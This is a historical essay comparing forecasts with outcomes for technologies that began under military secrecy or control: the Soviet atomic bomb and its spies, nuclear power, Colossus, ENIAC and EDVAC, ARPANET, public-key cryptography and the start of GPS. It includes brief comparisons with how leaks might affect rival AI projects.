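The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, warned the War Department in June 1945 that Russian scientists could retrace the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to conceal it. This forecast was broadly right. An informed reader can probably now design a bomb, but that knowledge has not given anyone outside a government programme a usable one.

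### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American forecasts of this event nearly meet the conditions for a fair test, because many of the forecasters knew the field and committed themselves in advance. The table lists some of these forecasts, most of which appear in Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, while Time's *Science* reported the chemist Irving Langmuir's view after he had visited the Soviet Union.

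| Forecaster | Made in | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American lead |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps late 1947 |
| Irving Langmuir | About 1946 | Perhaps three years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
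| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |

The official forecast of the first Soviet bomb was much too late. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave it to Truman in a memorandum dated 6 July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He gave mid-1950 as "the earliest date by which it is remotely possible" that the Soviet Union might have a bomb, and mid-1953 as "the most probable date". The Soviet test came nearly a year before the first date and almost four years before the second. The error was serious, though smaller than the five years or more that Langan Riekhof and Lin allege.

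The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. In October 1946 its analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years they leaned towards 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, blames their confidence in pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in eastern Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was refining uranium, and it was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore and kept their estimate. They repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

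Groves's estimate was less accurate, although he knew more about building bombs than anyone. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that Groves had asked American industrialists how the Soviet Union would manage. A DuPont official told him that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant "pound itself to death", and a Union Carbide executive thought the Soviets would need ten years to build a gas-diffusion plant like the American one for enriching uranium. In June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if it had the complete American blueprints.

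Gordin finds that forecasters with more access to secrets tended to give later dates for the first Soviet bomb, and were less accurate. Groves knew, for example, that the United States and its allies had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. The purchases slowed the Soviet project considerably, but Groves had not allowed for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs, strip factories from occupied Europe and send people across Central Asia to look for ore. Physicists such as Bethe did better partly because they gave less weight to industry, so they may have been right for a poor reason.

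The successful forecasts are also less impressive given that guesses ranged from two years to never, so somebody was likely to be close. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) says the US Air Force was the only institution to get the date right, but Gordin notes that the prospect of an early Soviet bomb also suited the Air Force, which would deliver America's own bombs. Many people said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948, without making clear whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile.

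On balance, this is a real case of a secret military technology spreading sooner than most insiders had forecast, though only to another government.

### What the spies contributed

Soviet agents took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. In September 1941, John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, had already sent the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists made the case for a bomb. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned from stolen papers that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. They had wrongly concluded that reactors needed enriched uranium because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator. Once they thought of arranging the uranium in lumps, they quickly found a working layout.

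By October 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. The design used plutonium, which suited the Soviet Union because its poor ore made separating enough uranium for a gun-type bomb slow and expensive. The leak therefore weakened the Western effort to control uranium.

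David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is probably the fullest study in English, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate for when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without this intelligence. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which quotes him, accepts that spying saved roughly two or three years. Ord estimates one to two years. Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists rechecked everything the spies sent so laboriously, though he agrees that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so some saving seems likely, but all these figures are informed guesses.

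Ord infers from these leaks that an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas. He expects rivals to get each idea roughly two months to two years after the breakthrough, which would leave them "only just behind".

The Soviet Union had a summary of the MAUD report about two months after the British finished it, and learned about plutonium about two years after American chemists had isolated it. But nearly four years passed between Fuchs's description of the implosion bomb and the Soviet test, because a country with the design still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium. Leaked ideas help a rival catch up quickly only when it already has the materials and facilities to use them.

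If Holloway is right that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 even without leaks, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly by two or three years. That supports Ord's advice not to leave safety work until the end, but it also means the rival's own competence mattered at least as much as leaks. The hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusion, supports the same conclusion. Smyth noted that the United States had officially released nothing about it, yet the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the first American one.

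Ord admits that the Soviet spies may have been unusually lucky, since many educated people in the West sympathised with communism. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that if AI progress comes mainly from training larger models on more computing power, stolen abstract ideas will help a rival less, although stolen engineering details could still be useful.

### Kennedy's fifteen or twenty nuclear powers

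Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975.

China joined them in 1964, and Israel almost certainly had an unannounced bomb by about 1967. India exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974. That made six nuclear states in 1970 and seven in 1975, when Kennedy had feared there would be more than twice as many. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

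Kennedy qualified his warning with "unless we are successful" because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. He got a partial ban that August, and in 1968 countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. So his figures may have been reasonable for a world without these agreements. They also show that technical ability is a weak basis for forecasting. In their 1946 article, Bethe and Seitz had considered Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. Sweden and Switzerland later did serious work on a bomb and gave it up, and Argentina never built one. Many countries that could have had the bomb decided that an American security guarantee, a treaty or the money saved was worth more to them than the weapon.

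### Electricity from the atom

The first civilian benefits came a year after Hiroshima. In August 1946, the reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee supplied radioactive carbon to a cancer hospital in St Louis. Radioisotopes then became common tools in medicine and research.

Nuclear power took longer. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries with nuclear material should share some of it for peaceful uses, a programme called Atoms for Peace. The following year the U.S. Congress declared atomic energy "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes" and let private companies own reactors under licence. A small Soviet station began supplying electricity in June 1954. In 1956 Britain opened Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for weapons. The first large American station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started in December 1957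 with a reactor that grew out of the Navy's work on ship propulsion. Nuclear power was a military spin-off, and it reached customers about nine to twelve years after the bomb, sooner than sceptics such as Ernest Rutherford had expected before the war.

Forecasts of how far nuclear power would spread were much too high. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Some of his defenders say he was thinking of fusion, which the Commission was then researching in secret, but nobody has produced such cheap electricity from fusion either. By 1962 Smyth was conceding that nuclear power had proved more expensive than people had hoped.

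In 1962 the Commission expected about 40 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 1980. Utilities then began ordering reactors in large numbers, and by 1967 the Commission had raised its 1980 forecast to around 150 gigawatts. Actual capacity that year was just over 50 gigawatts. In the early 1970s the Commission expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000. At roughly a gigawatt each, they would have supplied more electricity than the whole country used in 1970.

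In 2000 the United States had 104 reactors with a capacity of just under 100 gigawatts, about a tenth of the forecast. Demand for electricity had grown much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, construction costs had soared, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had made licensing harder. Utilities cancelled more than 100 orders. The forecasters had assumed that a few years of rapid growth would continue for three decades. Reactors already worked, so the lack of a scientific breakthrough can't explain the error.

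Nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of American electricity. The public can use it by switching on a light, but only licensed operators can own a reactor.

### Why nobody owns an atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons have stayed out of private hands, which would have surprised some well-informed people. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, judged that if things continued as they were, a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was "more likely than not". No such attack occurred in that decade. As with Kennedy's warning, governments may have prevented some of what he feared, in this case by securing or removing poorly guarded material.

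The main obstacle to building a bomb is obtaining the fissile material. In Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs, Oak Ridge, which mostly enriched uranium, took 60% of the money, the Hanford plutonium works took 20%, and Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, took 4%. The Nth Country physicists had reproduced the design work, the cheapest of the three. Enriching uranium takes a large plant because the isotope that a uranium bomb needs makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical works that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

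Governments can also guard material in ways they cannot guard an idea. The 1946 Act gave the American government ownership of all fissile material produced in the country. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) prohibited possessing or transferring any without the Commission's authorisation, and when Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, it still required licences. International inspectors count material in civil plants in most other countries. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of stolen highly enriched uranium in 1994, one of the largest known thefts.

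Money alone has not overcome this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had rich members and trained scientists, and in 1993 it looked for uranium on a sheep station it had bought in Australia. It never came close to building a nuclear weapon. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve gas it could make from chemicals.

Enriched uranium has become easier to produce since 1945. The wartime projects gave up on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but small teams made them work after the war with what Ord calls relatively minor innovations. Centrifuges proved about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Pakistan used centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to the governments of Iran, Libya and North Korea. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of precisely made machines and a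 supply of uranium, and no group without state backing is known to have built one.

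## Did computers and the internet come out of military secrecy?

Two of the earliest electronic computers, the American ENIAC and the British Colossus, were secret wartime projects, like the atomic bomb. ENIAC's first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The US Army announced ENIAC about six months after the war and let its builders teach outsiders how to design a better machine, but Britain broke up most of its Colossus machines and officially said nothing about them for thirty years. The military also funded ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, but ARPANET's engineers published their work almost from the start.

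### Colossus and ENIAC

The German high command encrypted its teleprinter messages with the Lorenz machine, which used twelve wheels to combine the text with a stream of apparently random characters. To read a message, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England had to find where each wheel had started. Colossus sped up the search. It read the intercepted message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, imitated the wheels electronically, and counted how often a chosen logical condition held between the message and the imitated wheels' output. The right starting position usually gave a count clearly different from the one expected by chance, unlike most of the others.

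Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office, proposed Colossus in February 1943. It needed well over a thousand valves, the British name for vacuum tubes, and staff at Bletchley Park doubted that so many could work together reliably. Flowers knew from telephone equipment that valves mostly failed when switched on, so he planned to leave them running. With his research station's support and some of his own money, he had the first Colossus working that December. Bletchley Park had ten by the end of the war in Europe.

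The Army commissioned ENIAC in 1943 from the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, where John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert finished it in late 1945. It could do full arithmetic, and its users could set it up for almost any numerical problem, whereas Colossus could do little more than count. Setting up a new problem meant resetting switches and moving cables, which could take days. The Army showed ENIAC to the public on 14 February 1946, after keeping it secret for less than three years.

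Some of the ideas behind these machines were older and had no military origin. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in a 1936 mathematics paper. John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, was building an electronic calculator before the United States entered the war, and Mauchly spent several days looking at it in 1941. An American judge ruled in 1973 that ENIAC's inventors had derived the electronic digital computer from Atanasoff.

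### How the EDVAC design spread

While still building ENIAC, Eckert and Mauchly began planning a successor called EDVAC. It would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, as nearly all later computers do. Users could then change the program by loading new instructions instead of moving cables, and the machine could alter its own instructions as it ran.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who was also advising Los Alamos, joined the discussions and wrote up the design by hand on train journeys to New Mexico. Herman Goldstine, the Army's security officer on the ENIAC project, had the manuscript typed and in June 1945 sent 24 copies of *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* to people close to the project. Copies soon circulated around the world.

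Only von Neumann's name was on the draft, and people have argued ever since about who had the idea. *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (Randell, 1972), which draws largely on letters from people who were there, credits the whole group and finds that its reports inspired computer designers in many countries. Eckert and Mauchly also lost a patent because Goldstine had circulated the draft. In 1947 the Army's lawyers concluded that it counted as a publication, so it was too late to patent what it described, and anyone could build a stored-program computer without a licence.

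In July and August 1946 the Moore School ran an eight-week course on computer design for about thirty invited engineers and mathematicians. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended only the last part, then went home to build EDSAC, which ran its first program in May 1949. J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, helped pay for EDSAC and based its own office computer, LEO, on it. Von Neumann built a machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and shared the plans, and laboratories in Los Alamos, Illinois, Stockholm and Sydney built related machines. Eckert and Mauchly started a company, and the US Census Bureau received their first UNIVAC in 1951.

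American codebreakers learned about computers from the same course. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who once had access to the classified literature, told Randell that everything he had found there on early codebreaking computers derived from ENIAC and EDVAC. A memorandum by someone who had attended the 1946 course seemed to have persuaded the government to support computer development, and it was still classified more than twenty years later. The Navy's codebreakers then ordered a computer called Atlas from Engineering Research Associates, a Minnesota company, which delivered it in 1950 and soon offered a version to ordinary customers. Within about six years, the design had moved from a secret Army project to an open course, then to a secret Navy machine, and then to a commercial product.

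### What did secrecy about Colossus cost?

Britain kept two of the Colossus machines for its signals intelligence agency, now called GCHQ, and dismantled the rest. According to a GCHQ statement quoted in Silicon UK's *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer*, Flowers had to hand over his documents, partly because the machine's methods remained useful until the early 1960s. Flowers remembered burning the drawings in a boiler on orders, and both accounts may be true.

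In the summer of 1970 Donald Michie, who had worked at Bletchley, asked the Cabinet Office to release some information about the wartime computers. Security officials refused, although *Scientific American* had mentioned a British wartime electronic computer in 1966 and another Bletchley veteran, Jack Good, had just published an outline of its specifications. The National Archives' *Colossus computer* lists a Cabinet Office file, dated July 1970 to March 1976, on releasing the information, so officials evidently took years to settle the question.

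The government released photographs and a one-page description of Colossus in 1975. GCHQ has since claimed that the machine's existence became public only in the early 2000s. *Colossus at 80* (Randell, 2024) counters this claim by citing the 1975 release and Randell's own officially cleared paper of June 1976. GCHQ may have been thinking of the 500-page technical report on the codebreaking, which it did not release until October 2000.

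The staff of Colossus could not talk about it, but several went on to build computers. Allen Coombs and William Chandler worked on MOSAIC, a computer the Post Office's research station completed for the Ministry of Supply. Harry Fensom used his Colossus experience when designing ERNIE, the machine that picked winning numbers for Britain's Premium Bonds. Turing, who knew about Colossus but had not designed it, planned the ACE computer at the National Physical Laboratory. Max Newman, whose section at Bletchley had used the machines, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University. Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn ran the first electronic stored-program computer, the "Baby", at the university in June 1948.

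How much the Baby owed to Bletchley is disputed. Williams recalled that Newman and Turing had taken him and Kilburn "by the hand" and explained how computers worked. The University of Manchester's *Newman's Contribution to the Mark 1 Machines* calls parts of Williams's account seriously misleading, and Turing did not join the university until some months after the Baby first ran. *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?* (Anderson, 2007) replies in effect that every step from the codebreaking machines to the Baby involved Turing, Newman or both. That is true but doesn't show that they brought a design with them. Good, who had worked with Newman at both Bletchley and Manchester, thought the wartime machine had influenced Manchester's later computers, but less than von Neumann's IAS plans had.

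The Colossus engineers took mostly tacit knowledge from the project. Flowers told Randell that they knew electronic switching so well that they could start on stored-program computers as soon as they heard of them, but that a shortage of money eventually stopped them. Secrecy may have contributed to the shortage, since he could hardly show a sceptical official the ten machines he had already built. Secrecy certainly denied him and his colleagues public recognition.

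The damage to computing in general was probably smaller. Colossus did one specialised job, so publishing its design would not have given anyone a general-purpose computer. Its most valuable secret was that a machine with thousands of valves could run reliably, and ENIAC proved that in public in February 1946. Britain also built the first two working electronic stored-program computers, the Baby and EDSAC, despite the secrecy. But the secrecy did prevent anyone outside a small circle from building on Colossus in the way that dozens of teams built on EDVAC.

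### How many computers would the world need?

Some of the best-informed people in Britain expected the country to need very few computers. According to Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015), Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of the National Physical Laboratory, thought in 1946 that one machine might well be enough for the whole country. Douglas Hartree, who had more experience with calculating machines than almost anyone in Britain, told Vivian Bowden of the electronics company Ferranti that the three computers then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) traces this story to a lecture Bowden gave in 1969, nearly twenty years after the conversation. Bowden added that Hartree used to tell the story at his own expense, which makes it more believable.

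The most famous forecast of this kind is probably not genuine. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. IEEE Computer Society labels the remark "probably apocryphal", and Bott (2005), in *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports the doubts of Watson's biographer Kevin Maney. IBM traces the story to a shareholders' meeting in April 1953, where Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for one model, the IBM 701. The company had shown its plans to about 20 organisations, expected five orders and came back with 18.

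The military helped create the market for the IBM 701 without keeping the computer secret. IBM designed the machine, first called the "Defense Calculator", after asking the government how the company could help in the Korean War. Its early customers were mostly government bodies and defence contractors, but IBM announced it publicly in April 1952.

IBM underestimated demand for the 701 by less than it seems. Its guess of five orders was for a single sales trip. The trip brought in 18 orders from 20 visits, a very good result for a machine that rented for at least $12,000 a month. Jones describes an internal proposal from January 1951 that suggested IBM might make up to 30 machines. IBM made 19, according to Columbia University's *The IBM 701 Defense Calculator*, so its first planning figure was, if anything, too high. Its managers were more clearly wrong about price. *History of Computer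 Communications* recounts Watson Jr.'s "total amazement" that customers accepted a much higher one.

The smaller IBM 650, announced in July 1953, provides much better evidence. IBM executives expected to sell about 50 and eventually installed nearly 2,000. History of Information's *The IBM 650 "Magnetic Drum Data Processing Machine"* shows how quickly IBM raised its forecast. By mid-1955 customers had more than 75, and IBM expected to deliver over 700 more within a few years. A year later it was making one a day. The executives knew the product, had talked to customers and had estimated demand in advance, yet their forecast was still far too low. They were used to selling computers for scientific calculation, but the first 650 went to an insurance company, which was using it within an hour to calculate its agents' commissions.

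Households could not afford a computer until its central circuits could fit on a single chip, the microprocessor. Intel developed the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 for a Japanese calculator company. Military orders had supported earlier chips, however, and the economist Vernon Ruttan gives military procurement much of the credit for the computer industry. Hobbyists could buy a computer kit in 1975, and ready-made home computers went on sale in 1977.

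| Year | US households with a computer | US households with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% | Not measured |
| 1989 | 15% | Not measured |
| 1993 | 23% | Not measured |
| 1997 | 37% | 18% |
| 2000 | 51% | 42% |
| 2003 | 62% | 55% |

It took about 54 years from ENIAC's unveiling for half of American households to own a computer. IBM's forecasts from the 1950s were about businesses and laboratories, so they can't be used to judge whether that was early or late.

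Colossus passes the first two parts of the four-part test because it was secret and military, but it fails the third because its design did not reach the public while it was still useful. ENIAC meets more of the test. It was also secret and military, but its descendants reached the public, and businesses bought far more of them than IBM had forecast. However, ENIAC's design spread only after the secrecy ended, helped by people who had worked on the project and wanted others to copy it.

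### ARPANET had military money but few secrets

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began building in the late 1960s. Surviving a nuclear war, often given as ARPANET's purpose, was the aim of an earlier proposal by Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Baran wanted to cut messages into small blocks and send each one along whichever route was still working. RAND published his main study in eleven unclassified volumes in 1964. He later explained that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union also had communications that could survive an attack, because neither side would then have to fire first for fear of losing control.

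ARPA, which was paying for expensive computers at universities around the country, had the more ordinary goal of letting researchers use each other's machines. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project, presented his plan at an open conference in Tennessee in October 1967. There he heard a paper from the National Physical Laboratory, a civilian lab in Britain, where Donald Davies had independently come up with the same method as Baran and named the blocks "packets". Roberts learned of Baran's work through the British group, and their public talk helped shape the network that the Pentagon was paying for.

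The first message on the ARPANET went from the University of California, Los Angeles, to the Stanford Research Institute on 29 October 1969. By the end of the year the network had four nodes, with the other two in Santa Barbara and Utah. The researchers recorded their technical decisions in notes called Requests for Comments, which they circulated freely. The network's builders described its hardware at a computing conference in 1970. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a way to connect separate networks. Their method developed into TCP/IP, the set of rules that the internet still uses.

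In the 1970s Cerf also helped the National Security Agency design a secured version of the internet, but it relied on classified encryption that he could not share with his academic colleagues. They went ahead without it, and their openly documented version spread around the world with little security built in.

An engineer in 1974 could read how ARPANET operated, but only institutions with a government connection could join it. Public use came much later, and the main obstacles were rules about who could connect, the cost of equipment and a lack of interest from telephone companies, not secrecy. In the early 1970s, AT&T turned down the chance to take over the network.

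### From a research network to the public internet

In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational users from ARPANET to a separate network called MILNET. Of ARPANET's 113 nodes, 68 moved and 45 stayed on the research network. Both networks had adopted TCP/IP that January and could still exchange mail. The split gave the military tighter control over its traffic and made it easier for civilians to run the rest.

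The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, then took the lead. It had already helped to connect computer science departments that had no access to ARPANET. In 1986 it opened NSFNET, a national backbone that linked its supercomputer centres and, through regional networks, many universities. ARPANET closed in 1990. The NSF allowed the backbone to be used for research and education, including a company's research if the results were open, but not for ordinary commercial business.

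The NSF's ban on commercial traffic over its NSFNET backbone helped create a commercial internet, because companies that wanted to carry such traffic had to build their own links. PSINet and UUNET were selling connections by 1990, and the following year they and another carrier agreed to exchange traffic without using the NSF's backbone. In 1992 Congress gave the NSF more freedom to support networks that also carried commercial traffic. The agency switched off the backbone on 30 April 1995 and left long-distance traffic to private companies.

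The World Wide Web was a civilian invention, though it ran on the internet, a network with military origins. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to help scientists keep track of information. He announced it on public discussion groups in August 1991, and CERN gave up its rights to the software in April 1993. That year the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that was easy to install and displayed pictures and text together. Most people who say they first went online in the 1990s are remembering the web.

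A 1995 Times Mirror survey found that 14% of American adults were online, and by 2000 about half were. Worldwide, internet use did not reach half the population until around 2018. People now compare AI's adoption with these figures, but the comparison depends heavily on the starting date. The internet took about five years to spread from 14% of American adults to half of them, but thirty-one years to reach half if one counts from the first ARPANET message.

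### Did the internet spread sooner than forecast?

Early enthusiasts expected faster progress than they got. In 1968, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both directed ARPA's computing research, wrote that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. Twenty-five years later, most people had never sent an email.

By the mid-1990s some experts were making the opposite mistake and underestimating the internet. In *Newsweek* in February 1995, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had once tracked a hacker through military networks, mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July. In December Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting computers, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he put his column in a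 blender and ate it in front of an audience. Morgan Stanley's more optimistic *Internet Report* of early 1996 still projected only about 150 million users in 2000, when there were about 400 million.

Other forecasts from the same years were too high. Nicholas Negroponte, the head of the MIT Media Lab, expected the internet to have a billion users by 2000, but it reached that number around 2005. In 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate of more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Telephone companies laid far more cable than they could use, and several went bankrupt.

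One older forecast was close on how many American households would go online but wrong about the technology they would use. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, told the NSF that about 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Videotex was a way to read news, shop and send messages using a television and a telephone line. American videotex services failed within a few years, but 42% of households had internet access in 2000.

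The internet therefore meets only some parts of the four-part test. The military paid for much of the early work, but the network was never a secret project. It reached the public later than its founders had hoped and sooner than many commentators of the 1990s expected. By the 1990s, the disagreement was about how quickly people would adopt a technology that engineers had been describing in print for 25 years.

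## Which technologies did pass from military secrecy or control to the public?

Public-key cryptography and GPS fit the comparison better than the aeroplane, the laser or the internet. British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography in secret, but outsiders also discovered it independently, and it now protects ordinary shopping and banking online. The US Air Force runs GPS, which the American government opened to the public in stages. For most of the 1990s, the Air Force deliberately gave civilians a worse signal than it gave soldiers. By contrast, the public never got stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, and rival states took decades to build their own.

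### One key to lock, another to unlock

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, because the same key scrambled and unscrambled a message. Somebody had to deliver that key safely, and an army needed huge numbers of them. Public-key cryptography uses two keys. The recipient publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other, which is needed to unscramble it.

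James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ that protected the British government's communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that in the 1960s everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. A Bell Telephone report from October 1944 changed his mind. It proposed that the recipient of a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient knew what he had added and could subtract it. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the scrambling. In bed one night, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encryption could do the same, and within minutes he had a proof that it could.

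His internal report of January 1970 relied on look-up tables too large for anyone to build. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on prime numbers:

1. The recipient chooses two large primes, multiplies them and publishes the product, N.
2. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder.
3. The recipient uses the two primes to work out another power, which turns the remainder back into the message.

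With the small primes 3 and 11, N is their product, 33. To send the number 2, the sender raises 2 to the power 33, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 8. The recipient subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. She then needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 33 and divides by 20. The number 17 works, since 33 × 17 = 561. Raising 8 to the power 17 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. The primes are easy to find when N is 33, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find them when N has many hundreds of digits.

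Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line. Both know a small number x and a large number q. Each picks a private number, raises x to that power, and sends the other the remainder after dividing by q. Each then raises the remainder they received to the power of their own private number and again takes the remainder after dividing by q. Both get the same result, because the order of the powers does not matter, and they can use it as an ordinary key. An eavesdropper sees both of the remainders they sent but cannot easily work out either private number from them.

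### The secret that outsiders found again

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a computing conference in June 1976. That November they published the method Williamson had found. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) circulated the method now called RSA, after their initials. Ellis describes Cocks's version as a special case of RSA.

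GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years for the general idea and three and a half for the method based on primes. Its documented lead for Williamson's method was only about three months, because he did not write it up until August 1976, although Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. The agency seems to have gained little from its head start, as it was still considering possible applications in December 1977.

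The American researchers Diffie and Hellman were apparently unaware of the British work, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US defence profile. GCHQ disclosed it in December 1997 by publishing Ellis's history, a few days after Ellis died (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Ellis calls the public work a "rediscovery". Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also reached a related idea in 1974, so at least two groups outside government were working along similar lines.

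GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for almost 28 years, but this didn't keep the technology from the public. As with Leo Szilard's chain reaction, other capable people could reach the idea from published knowledge, in this case centuries-old number theory. They also had a reason to look for it, since businesses were starting to send valuable information between computers. And they could use the idea without having to obtain a material like uranium, which Szilard's chain reaction needed.

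The military also supported the open research. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work on RSA, which its inventors published in full in February 1978.

### PGP and the export controls

The US government could not make the idea secret again, so it restricted exports of products that used it. The law classed encryption software as a munition, and American companies needed a licence to sell strong versions abroad.

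In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email using RSA. He was worried about a Senate bill that would have pressed communications companies to give the government readable copies of messages. Other people posted PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a printed book, because the export rules covered software on a disk but not books.

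The controls had more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and sold one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are only about a trillion 40-bit keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version, using idle computers at his institutions.

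President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to ordinary trade controls in 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies sell strong encryption products to most countries after a technical review. The controls had delayed strong encryption for ordinary customers overseas, although anyone determined to have it could download PGP. In 2015 researchers found that the controls were still weakening security, because many websites accepted the old export-strength keys and an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them.

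It is hard to say that public-key cryptography reached the public early. Ellis's colleagues had thought it impossible, but they did not predict when the public would have it. Diffie and Hellman made something like a forecast in their November 1976 paper, where they wrote that cryptography stood "on the brink of a revolution" and thought hardware was already cheap enough to put strong encryption into cash dispensers and computer terminals. Most people first used public-key cryptography nearly twenty years later, through web browsers in the mid-1990s, probably without noticing.

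### GPS was public before it was finished

In 1973 the Pentagon merged competing Navy and Air Force projects into a single satellite navigation system. The Pentagon wanted to drop bombs more accurately and let its forces find their position without sending radio signals that would give them away. Some of the groundwork was secret, including an important 1966 study that, according to GPS World, stayed classified until August 1979. But the programme itself was public, and its designers included a signal for civilians.

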